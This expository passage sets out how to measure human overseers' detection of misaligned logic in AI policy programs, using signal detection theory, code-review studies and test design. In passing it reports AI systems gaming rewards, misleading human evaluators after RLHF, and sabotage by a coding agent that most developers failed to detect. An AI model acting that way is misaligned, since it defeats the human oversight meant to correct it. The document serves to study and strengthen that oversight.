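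Some faults can be found without reading the code. In Kangaroo, a second game from the same experiments, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents trained on the points scored well without completing the level, which anyone watching the screen could see. An overseer needs the code most for faults that don't show in ordinary play, like the one in Pong.

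### Measuring an overseer with two numbers

A researcher can test how well overseers detect misaligned logic by giving them a mix of flawed and sound programs and counting their verdicts. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of detection because, if 1% of the programs are flawed, an overseer who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time.

Measuring detection requires two rates. The hit rate H is the share of flawed programs that overseers reject for the right reason, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound programs that they reject. Rejecting more programs usually raises both rates, so a high hit rate alone doesn't show that overseers can tell flawed programs from sound ones.

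Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell them apart from the readiness to object. It assumes that each program leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion, that flawed programs arouse more of it on average, and that the overseer rejects a program when the suspicion passes a cut-off. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

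d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by flawed programs and by sound ones, measured in standard deviations. An overseer who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive value means the overseer is reluctant to reject programs.

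Suppose one overseer catches 60% of flawed programs and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about 0.29. A second overseer catches 80% and wrongly rejects 40%.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Second overseer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.29 |

The two overseers are equally good at telling flawed programs from sound ones. The second has a much higher hit rate only because they are more willing to call a program flawed.

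The distinction between d′ and c matters for anything meant to help human overseers, because a new code layout or a training course could change either one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction to language models that review recommendations, where a display of careful reasoning might make errors harder to recognise, which would lower d′, or make the models doubt everything more, which would move c.

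If an overseer catches all of a small set of flawed programs, the hit rate H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats checking AI-assisted work as a detection task, describes a common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed programs. Five hits out of five then become 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

Signal detection theory usually counts any rejection of a flawed program as a hit, but the definition of H used here also requires the overseer to reject it for the right reason. An overseer therefore gets no credit for rejecting the parcel robot's program because of its indentation. The stricter definition gives a somewhat lower d′ than the usual one, so researchers should report hits counted both ways.

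### What approval is worth when flaws are rare

Suppose the first overseer reviews 10,000 policy programs, 1% of which are flawed. For simplicity, assume this overseer never rejects a flawed program for the wrong reason.

| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 7,920 |
| Rejected | 60 | 1,980 |

Of the 7,960 approved programs, 40 are flawed, which is about 0.5%. Approval has therefore lowered the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.5%. In general, if a share p of all programs is flawed, the share among approved programs is

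p(1 − H) / (p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

When p is small, this is close to p multiplied by (1 − H)/(1 − F). Here the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half. For the second overseer it is 0.2/0.6, or one third, but the depot would lose 40% of its sound programs.

Only 60 of the 2,040 programs this overseer rejected are flawed, so an engineer who investigated the rejections would find a real fault about 3% of the time. They might well start to ignore the overseer's objections.

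Flaws may not be rare. If half of a depot's policies had learned to scan parcels repeatedly, the first overseer's approval of a policy would lower the chance that it is flawed from 50% to 33%.

An overseer can also choose how readily to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best criterion for objecting, which depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The table shows the results for an overseer with a d′ of 1.1 when 1% of programs are flawed.

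| Approving a flawed program is worse than rejecting a sound one by a factor of | Best H | Best F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 71% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 94% |

If missing a flaw is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound program, this overseer should approve almost everything. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the overseer should reject almost everything, and reading the programs barely affects the outcome. Moving the criterion can't fix this, because the overseer isn't sensitive enough. With a d′ of 3 and the same factor of 1,000, an overseer using the best criterion would catch about 99% of flawed programs and reject only 23% of sound ones.

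### Reviewers who were not looking for the fault

Nobody appears to have measured H and F for people reading policy programs. The closest evidence comes from programmers reviewing ordinary code with planted faults. Security flaws are a useful comparison because, like misaligned logic, they can exist in a program that does its job well.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people, most of them working software engineers, review a change to a Java program that introduced two security flaws. The new code wrote users' private details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, and the rest were told that the researchers were interested in security.

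| | No special instructions | Told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Private details in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

One participant who missed a flaw said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Two other groups also received a checklist of security problems, and one group's checklist was short and closely matched to the code. Neither checklist worked significantly better than the instruction alone.

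The instruction clearly helped, but it is less clear how. Every participant reviewed code that contained both flaws, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. Participants may have become better at recognising security flaws, or more willing to report anything that looked like one. The right-hand column is more relevant to an overseer, whose whole job is to look for misaligned logic. Even there, about half the reviewers missed one flaw and two fifths missed the other.

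Reviewers are also much more likely to find a familiar kind of flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check user input. For 80 of them, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the input runs as a database command, and 65% of them found the flaw. The other 66 reviewed code with a less familiar flaw that had the same root cause, and 14 (21%) found it.

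The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other, less familiar flaw did. Several of those who still missed it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. They would have rejected the program for the wrong reason, and fixing the bug they reported would have left the flaw in place.

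Misaligned logic is probably more like the second flaw than the first. Programmers learn to recognise SQL injection from textbook examples, but no textbook shows what a needless scan looks like, because whether a scan is needless depends on what the people running the depot want.

### Programs trained to win approval

Training may favour faults that escape notice, which planted faults are not designed to do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a small language model that wrote solutions to programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people approve of. Gathering enough human verdicts on programs would have been expensive, so the researchers instead rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this substitute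 because they had noticed that people judging programs usually wrote two or three simple tests.

Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before its training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, although they spent slightly longer on each of the later programs. The paper calls this the false-positive rate, but it is the miss rate when the task is to detect wrong programs, so the hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%. The training hardly improved the model's ability to solve the problems.

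The wrong programs were also harder to read than before, with fewer helper functions and more branches. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students gave up following the logic and relied on tests, which the model had learned to make its programs pass. In one earlier program, a reader could find the mistake in a clearly separated function, but in the later version the mistake was buried in nested loops.

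*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and reported serious problems. In one of the original study's tasks, the model answered questions about a story, but the training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this and other faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of teaching the model to mislead.

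The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have pushed the model towards dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task or the study with people. The ten students' verdicts therefore still show that people can approve more wrong programs after a change in how a model writes them, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary training on human approval would cause such a large change.

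If developers train a model on overseers' approval, the faults that overseers fail to question will become more common in its policy programs, just as misleading names will. This risk doesn't depend on any one experiment.

*Coding With "Enemy"*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by their AI coding agent.

### Experts who reject good code

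Most of these studies count misses but report little about false alarms. One of the few with relevant figures is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of well-known open-source projects reviewed proposed changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes included 47 by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these.

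These results don't show that experts have a false-alarm rate of 32%. The maintainers could reject a change for poor style as well as for faulty behaviour, and they worked without their usual automatic checks. They also judged the average accepted change to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters. Some of the changes may have had real faults that the original reviewers missed. With only 47 changes, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

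The result shows that one expert's past approval is a poor guide to what another will approve. It also shows why overseers should report misaligned behaviour separately from other complaints. If they reject a third of sound programs because they dislike the names or the layout, their rejections are weak evidence that a program is unsafe to use.

### AI reviewers as aids

An overseer might ask an AI system to review the program first. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether this helps people. They planted 48 problems in 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

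Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems with or without GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the problems on average, so the developers who had them added very little. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They weren't significantly faster or more confident.

This is probably because the AI's review directed the developers' attention. Those who had one mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, while those working alone looked in more varied places. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the AI's comments.

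With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and a newer model might help more. Developers who received the complete list usually kept everything on it, so a good enough AI review would raise their hit rate. But those developers didn't need to find anything themselves, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a planted problem missing from an otherwise excellent list.

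AI reviewers have since become much better at finding ordinary bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. On 1,000 open-source tasks, the best AI reviewer named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. These are hit rates without matching false-alarm rates, because the benchmark doesn't penalise a reviewer for making four mistaken comments alongside the right one.

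The remaining weaknesses are those that matter most for misaligned logic. The reviewers did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code, which is often needed to find a wrong priority between rules. Their results also fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs were impossible to recognise without knowing the project. Yang and colleagues also found that reviewers sometimes trusted a misleading comment or description, much as older models trusted misleading names.

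### Faults that only a specification reveals

A specification is a statement of what a program should do. Without one, some faults are impossible to detect, however skilled the reader. The depot in the earlier example wants idle robots to keep testing their scanners, while another depot uses the same program but wants each parcel scanned once. A reader who sees only the code, and doesn't know which depot it is for, has to treat both cases alike. The same share of such readers will therefore reject the program for each depot, so H equals F for this fault and d′ is 0.

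The argument applies equally to human and AI reviewers. In practice, both do better than it implies because they can guess part of the specification. For example, nearly everyone assumes that a robot should stop for people. Guessing helps less as requirements depend more on local knowledge.

Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on faults that were progressively harder to guess. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one planted fault each, and each model reviewed every function five times. Claude always found textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. The next five functions were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of these faults every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates between two dates by a method that the bond market doesn't use. In all five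 reviews of that function, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the calculation correct.

In the first attempt at this experiment, the functions' short descriptions stated the conventions by mistake, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove the conventions to test what the model could do without a specification.

The third experiment used four AI reviewers and five new faults. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini flagged this, and it did so in every review. Claude confidently presented the swapped figures as the real rules. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes may stand as a patient's main diagnosis, and the four reviewers missed it in all 20 reviews.

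These are small tests with faults chosen to make the point, and Zietsman presents them as indicative only. Still, the medical example illustrates a general limit on adding reviewers. If two overseers each have an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.20 and make independent mistakes, approval by both would lower a 1% chance of a flaw to about 0.25%. But if neither knows the rule that the program breaks, the second approval adds nothing.

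A specification's usefulness depends on what it covers. "Put every parcel on a shelf" exposes none of the four faults in the parcel robot's program. "Scan each parcel once, as you shelve it" exposes the repeat scans. "Stop for people, whatever else is happening" exposes both the missing rule and the rule that comes too late, and "charge when the battery falls below 15%" exposes the wrong threshold.

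Formal verification can check only the properties that somebody thought to write down, but this limits a human reader less. Somebody can write "scan each parcel once" without imagining a robot that scans for reward, because the sentence describes normal work. A reader can also check which sentence of the specification calls for each rule in the program. No sentence calls for an idle robot to scan, so the fifth rule would stand out even if the specification didn't mention the number of scans. To find a missing constraint, the reader does the reverse and looks for the rule that carries out each sentence.

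The specification should come from the people who want the work done. If the policy's author writes it, the specification may describe the program's faults as intended behavior, and a reader who compares it with the program will find no mismatch.

None of these experiments tested whether matching rules to sentences in this way helps human overseers. It may not, since the security checklists did no better than a plain instruction, although those checklists listed general dangers and did not describe the particular program's purpose.

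## How to build a test of overseers

Nobody knows how often people miss misaligned logic in a policy program, so anyone who wants to rely on overseers has to measure it. In the nine-step protocol below, some steps are based on experiments in code review, software testing and visual search, and the others are proposals. None of the experiments involved people approving an agent's policy.

| Step | In the parcel depot | Basis |
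|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Supervisors miss under 5% of flawed programs and reject under 20% of sound ones | Proposal |
| 2. Write down the intended behaviour | "Scan each parcel once, as you shelve it", and so on | Argument, with some evidence from AI reviewers |
| 3. Sample programs from the real generator | Draw them at random, clutter included | Evidence from AI reviewers |
| 4. Plant faults by class and run each program | Four classes, one fault per program | Evidence from software testing |
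| 5. Add sound programs | As many as there are flawed ones | Evidence from code review |
| 6. Recruit the people who will do the job | Shift supervisors | Proposal |
| 7. Fix the time and tools | Ten minutes, no simulator | Proposal |
| 8. Ask for the fault and a state in which it matters | "Idle, scanner free: it scans again" | Evidence for asking for the fault; the state is a proposal |
| 9. Set the pass rule in advance | No misses in 112 readings | Standard statistics |

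### The claim and the specification

A testable claim specifies the people, the programs, the faults, the working conditions and the error rates; "People can check policy programs" is too vague. For the depot, the claim might be, "After a day's training, shift supervisors with the specification and ten minutes per program will miss fewer than 5% of flawed programs of up to 40 lines, and reject fewer than 20% of sound ones." If the generator later produces 200-line programs, the result doesn't cover them.

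The people who want the work done should finish the specification before anyone chooses the faults. Otherwise its author may happen to spell out exactly the requirements that the planted faults break, which would make the test much easier than the real job.

The specification needs checking too. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review 114 pairs of hardware designs written as code. Each pair had a correct and a faulty version, and a model saw one version at a time. There was only one version that all 12 models misjudged, and the cause was a mismatch between the specification and the supposedly correct code. If nearly every overseer rejects the same program that the experimenters labeled correct, the experimenters should suspect an error in the specification or the label.

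### Planting faults

The test programs should be a random sample of what the generator produces, not the tidy examples that tend to appear in papers. If a search leaves useless loops in its programs, overseers will have to read those loops, so the test should include them.

The experimenters plant a fault by changing one thing in a sound program. Software testers call the result a mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes two useful filters for mutants. The first removes any mutant that the project's existing tests catch, because developers would never have accepted that change. The second keeps a remaining mutant only if some new test can detect it, because a change that no test can detect is not a fault.

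Both filters also apply to policies. A planted fault is unrealistic if it lowers the reward so much that the search would have discarded the program, or if an automatic check would have stopped the program before an overseer saw it. A planted change isn't a fault if the robot acts the same with or without it in every state that can arise.

The table applies the second filter to the four classes of misaligned logic. It starts from the parcel program without its rule about rescanning the last parcel. Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations.

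| Planted fault | Combinations in which the robot acts differently | A state that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: an idle robot scans again | 3 | No parcel waiting, scanner free |
| Missing constraint: no rule about people | 26 | Person near, parcel waiting |
| Wrong priority: people come after fetching | 26 | Person near, parcel waiting |
| Wrong threshold: charge at 3% | 0 | Battery at 10%, parcel waiting |

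Running the programs reveals details that are easy to miss on paper. In one of the three combinations for the wrong target, the robot is carrying a parcel while none is waiting. That can't occur, because a carried parcel counts as waiting. The combinations record only whether the battery is low, so the wrong threshold shows up only when someone runs the program with a charge between 3% and 15%.

The missing rule and the misplaced rule make the robot behave the same way, provided that "wait" and "stop" both mean standing still. So if overseers catch one of these faults more often than the other, the difference must come from the text.

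Fixed rules, such as "delete one condition" or "move a rule down two places", make mutants that another team can reproduce. A language model can write more natural mutants that fit the surrounding code. However, *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares the two approaches on the cloud software OpenStack, warns that a model may change several things at once or replace too much of the original. A model's output is also not necessarily representative or reproducible. A reasonable compromise is to generate faults with the model, keep those that change one rule, and store the resulting programs.

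Planting a fault can also leave clues to it. Feitelson criticises an experiment in which the faulty program called the wrong one of two helper functions. The program never used the right helper and had no other use for the wrong one, so an alert reader could find the fault without understanding the code. Similarly, if `scanner_free` appears in a parcel program only when someone has planted the scanning fault, readers will soon learn to look for that name, so some sound programs should use it too.

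### Sound programs as controls

If a test contains no sound programs, an overseer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Half of the programs each overseer reads should therefore be sound, and some of the sound ones should look odd for a good reason.

One way to do this is to give half the readers a specification for a depot where each parcel should be scanned once, and the other half a specification for a depot where idle robots should keep testing their scanners. Everyone reads the same program, which includes repeat scans, so readers can do better than chance only by using the specification. Nobody appears to have tried this, though it would take almost no resources.

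The experimenters must also check that each program is correctly labeled as flawed or sound, because an error rate of a few percent in the labels would ruin a test that allows overseers a miss rate of 5%. In Mahmud's first set of 120 pairs, six of the "faulty" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers seemed to miss. Yang and colleagues collected real bugs to test AI reviewers, checked 40 of the bugs by hand, and judged 37 to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

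### Readers, time and what counts as a hit

If depot supervisors will approve the policies, they should take the test, because they know what a scan is for and computer science students may not. They should take it during working hours, because volunteers drop out. Braz and colleagues got usable data from 150 of the 522 people who opened their online experiment on security flaws. Feitelson warns that people who find the task hard may be more likely to leave, in which case the results would overstate overseers' ability.

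Participants should have the same time and tools that overseers will have on the job. Ten minutes per program is a common limit. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, allowed up to ten minutes for Python files averaging 77 lines. Experimenters have to withhold the simulator to test whether people can verify a policy by reading it. If overseers will have a simulator on the job, a separate group should be tested with one.

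A test of overseers starts with a few trial runs. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* describes nine, which the researchers used to adjust the code and the instructions. They also put an ordinary bug alongside the security flaw to check that participants were making an effort, and 76 of the 146 found that bug.

For a rejection to count as a hit, the overseer has to say which rule is wrong or missing, name a state in which it matters, and say what the robot does there and what it should do. A computer can check most of this by running the flawed program and the correct version in that state. If both do the same thing, the overseer hasn't found the fault.

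Requiring reviewers to explain the defect is stricter than asking only for a verdict, and Mahmud's results suggest that this matters most for weak reviewers. Across the AI models, 94% of correct rejections identified the real defect. But the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty and correctly explained the defect in only 41% of the faulty designs.

Overseers should also write their explanation before their verdict. When Mahmud had three AI models do this, their accuracy rose by an average of eight percentage points. Telling the models to reason carefully *after* giving a verdict did not help. People may not work the same way. Having to name a state may also make overseers read more carefully, in which case the test will overstate how well they verify policies on the job unless they have to fill in the same form there.

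### Setting the pass rule

Suppose the depot wants to be 95% confident that its overseers miss fewer than 5% of flawed programs. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching every one of *n* flawed programs would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 59, where it is 0.048. So it is enough for the overseers to catch all of 59 flawed programs.

A rule that allows no misses can fail even good overseers. The table lists rules that allow a few misses but provide the same assurance, and shows how often overseers with a true miss rate of 1% would pass each one.

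| Misses allowed | Flawed programs needed | Chance of passing with a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

These figures assume that every reading is independent. In practice a careful person tends to catch several faults and a careless one to miss several, so four readings by one person are worth less than four by different people. The usual correction is the design effect,

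1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of flawed programs per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With four programs each and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The depot then needs about 59 × 1.9 = 112 readings of flawed programs, which means 28 people. The figure of 0.3 is a guess, and the trial runs should provide a better one.

Giving each person more programs is a poor substitute for finding more people. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of readings by one person counts as only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent readings. The depot would therefore need at least 18 people, however many programs each of them read. This minimum applies if the people tested represent a larger group of future overseers. If the depot has six supervisors and will never use anyone else, it can give each of them 59 flawed programs and judge each supervisor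 separately.

The 28 people also shouldn't all read the same four flawed programs, because the result would then be weak evidence about any other faults.

The rule for false alarms works the same way. To show that the rate is below 20%, the depot could accept up to 6 wrong rejections in 59 independent readings of sound programs, or roughly 11 in the 112 readings that the same 28 people would provide.

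In experiments on ordinary code, reviewers often found around half of the planted faults, which suggests that most overseers would fail such a test badly. The test would still be worth running because even a rough result would be useful. If overseers caught 60% of the faults, the estimate of their true detection rate would range from about 47% to 73%, which is enough to show that the depot should not rely on reading alone.

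### The same fault in eight versions

A depot may also want to know what would help its overseers. Nesting, names and length can each take two forms, which gives eight versions of a program. In a factorial design, researchers test all eight, so every reading provides information about all three features.

| Layout | Names | Length | Group A sees | Group B sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Good | Short | Flawed | Sound |
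| Flat | Good | Long | Sound | Flawed |
| Flat | Poor | Short | Sound | Flawed |
| Flat | Poor | Long | Flawed | Sound |
| Nested | Good | Short | Sound | Flawed |
| Nested | Good | Long | Flawed | Sound |
| Nested | Poor | Short | Flawed | Sound |
| Nested | Poor | Long | Sound | Flawed |

Nobody should read the same policy twice, because anyone who has found its fault once will find it again. The design therefore needs eight policies, each with its own fault. Every reader gets all eight policies, one in each version, and the pairing of policies with versions changes from reader to reader. Each reader sees four flawed programs, split evenly between flat and nested, well and poorly named, and short and long. A full set takes 16 readers and 128 program texts, most of which a script can produce. The order should be random, since people get tired. Naming experiments already use a simpler version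 of this design. In Hofmeister and colleagues' experiment, each person's six functions came from a pool of 18 variants, as Wyrich and colleagues note.

A script can rename things and rearrange conditions without changing what the robot does, but lengthening a program is harder. Useless lines, repeated rules and extra working rules all lengthen a program but probably affect readers differently. Extra working rules are best for predicting how overseers will cope with more complicated policies. Nesting also adds lines, so the "short" nested program will be a little longer than the short flat one.

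Suppose flattening raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%. If all the readings were independent, researchers would need about 152 readings of flawed programs in each layout, or 76 people reading four each, to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Correlation between one person's readings reduces the number of people needed, because each reader serves as their own comparison. With a correlation of 0.3, about 54 people are enough, and 64 would make four full sets.

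Researchers would need about four times as many people to detect an interaction, such as poor names doing more harm in long programs than in short ones, as to detect a main effect of the same size. They should treat any interaction found in a study of 64 readers as a hint.

### Adding concrete cases or an AI reviewer

Two kinds of help should be tested on separate groups of people. One group could judge concrete cases, as in the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, and the other could have an AI review. The groups need to be separate because someone who has just answered a question about an idle robot and its scanner will look for that fault in the next program, whatever help they have. Separate groups rule out comparing people with themselves, so the test would need more people, about 72 in each group to detect a rise from 60% to 75%.

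Prasad and colleagues' procedure is a good model for the first group. Participants practised on three or four cases with feedback, and were told to follow the stated specification even if they would have read the description differently. They could revise their answers before moving on. The researchers have published their data and study software.

The cases must come from comparing programs that the depot would really have. The depot would not have a correct version of each flawed program, so the experimenters must not let the tool compare the two. That comparison would lead overseers straight to the fault.

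Overseers in the AI group should give one verdict before they see the AI's review and another afterwards. Comparing the two would show how many faults the review helped them find and how many they had found but dismissed after reading it. For some of the flawed programs, the review should be excellent except that it omits the planted fault, a case that Tufano and colleagues didn't test.

False alarms need as much attention as hits in this group. Mahmud's AI reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, and some rejections relied on requirements that weren't in the specification. An overseer who trusts such a reviewer will reject good policies. But error rates varied widely, and the best models rejected only about 2% of correct designs.

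### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Experimenters know how many faults a test contains, but nobody knows how many there are in the programs overseers read at work. Two overseers can estimate that number by reading the same programs separately and checking how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose two overseers read the same batch of programs, one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and they have 8 in common. The second overseer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If the second overseer finds two thirds of all faults, then 10 is two thirds of the total, and the total is

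12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so one remains. The Chapman estimate, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of 14.9.

The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If the batch contains five more faults that neither overseer can recognise, the true total is 20, but the estimate is still 15. This error is the most worrying one here because misaligned logic that looks like good practice is likely to fool both overseers.

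Other mistakes make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares false matches to the "ghost" animals that ecologists create when they misidentify one. If two of the first overseer's 12 reports aren't real faults, the correct estimate is 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5. Overseers who divide the work between them will overlap less, which also inflates the estimate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a plausible estimate doesn't show that the assumptions hold.

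Software researchers have used the method since 1992. Takamatsu and colleagues describe two experiments in which 12 and 13 professionals inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the true counts. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) evaluated many versions of the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They recommend a model in which some defects are harder to find than others, together with an estimator called the jackknife. With two overseers, the simplest form of the jackknife takes the number of faults found and adds half the number that only one overseer found. Here that is 14 plus half of 6, which gives an estimated total of 17 faults, three of them unfound.

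The difference between one and three remaining faults shows that two readers can't establish much. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. An estimate from only two is a good reason to keep looking if it is high, but not a reason to stop if it is low.

Planting faults is another way to estimate how many real faults there are. If overseers find 8 of 10 planted faults and also 4 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real ones, so there are 5 in all. This works only if planted and real faults are equally hard to find.

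### Planted faults and real ones

Planted bugs may be easier to catch than real ones. For 42 of Mahmud's designs, the AI models reviewed one version with a planted bug and one with a real bug, which a language model had made while trying to write correct code. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right.

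If people also miss real faults about three times as often as planted ones, the last estimate is far too low. Overseers who miss 20% of planted faults would miss about 60% of real ones. The 4 real faults they found would then be about 40% of the total, so there would be about 10 real faults, with about 6 still to find.

Software testing provides better evidence that planted faults resemble real ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers at Google had fixed. For 70% of them, at least one planted fault, or mutant, was "coupled" to the bug, meaning that the tests that exposed the bug also exposed the mutant, and the earlier tests had exposed neither. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that people find planted and real faults equally easy to see.

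The remaining 30% are more relevant to misaligned logic. Petrović and colleagues looked closely at 50 of these bugs and could think of no general kind of mutation that would have helped with 23 of them. They conclude that mutants can show whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. The parcel robot's fifth rule, for example, correctly implements something the depot doesn't want.

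There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about using mutants. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says the case for them depends partly on the "competent programmer hypothesis", which holds that programmers write code that is nearly right. A policy found by searching for reward was not written by a programmer trying to meet the depot's needs, so its faults may be large and well integrated into the code.

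Experimenters should grow some of the faults instead of planting them all. They can give the real generator a reward with a known flaw, such as one that counts scans, and keep the programs that exploit it. They know what is wrong with the reward, and running a program shows whether it exploits the flaw. Faults grown this way will be fewer and harder to classify, so they can't replace planted ones in the factorial design. But a test used for approval should include both and report them separately.

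### Faults that are rare

Half the programs in the test are flawed, but only one in a hundred may be flawed at work. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags, people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

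Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than reported, because the less precise studies tended to find the largest shifts.

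For overseers, this would mean that d′ carries over from the test to the job but the hit rate doesn't. Suppose overseers catch 80% of flawed programs in the test and wrongly reject 20% of sound ones. If their criterion shifts half a standard deviation toward accepting programs because flaws are rare at work, they will catch only 63% of flawed programs and reject 9% of sound ones. Their miss rate will nearly double, although they can still tell flawed programs from sound ones as well as before.

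None of these studies involved reading code. Looking at a bag takes seconds, and people may miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon or let their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) identify mind wandering as the main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. An overseer who must write an explanation for every program may be less prone to these lapses, but this needs to be tested.

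The direct test is to make flaws rarer. If one program in ten is flawed, each of the 28 people must read 40 programs to see four flawed ones. At ten minutes per program, that takes almost seven hours, which they can spread over a week. If one program in a hundred is flawed, seeing four would take each person 67 hours. A practical test could therefore compare results when half the programs are flawed with results when a tenth are, and treat the change as a warning about what happens when flaws are rarer still. The experimenters should not tell readers after each program whether they were right, because Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave this feedback.

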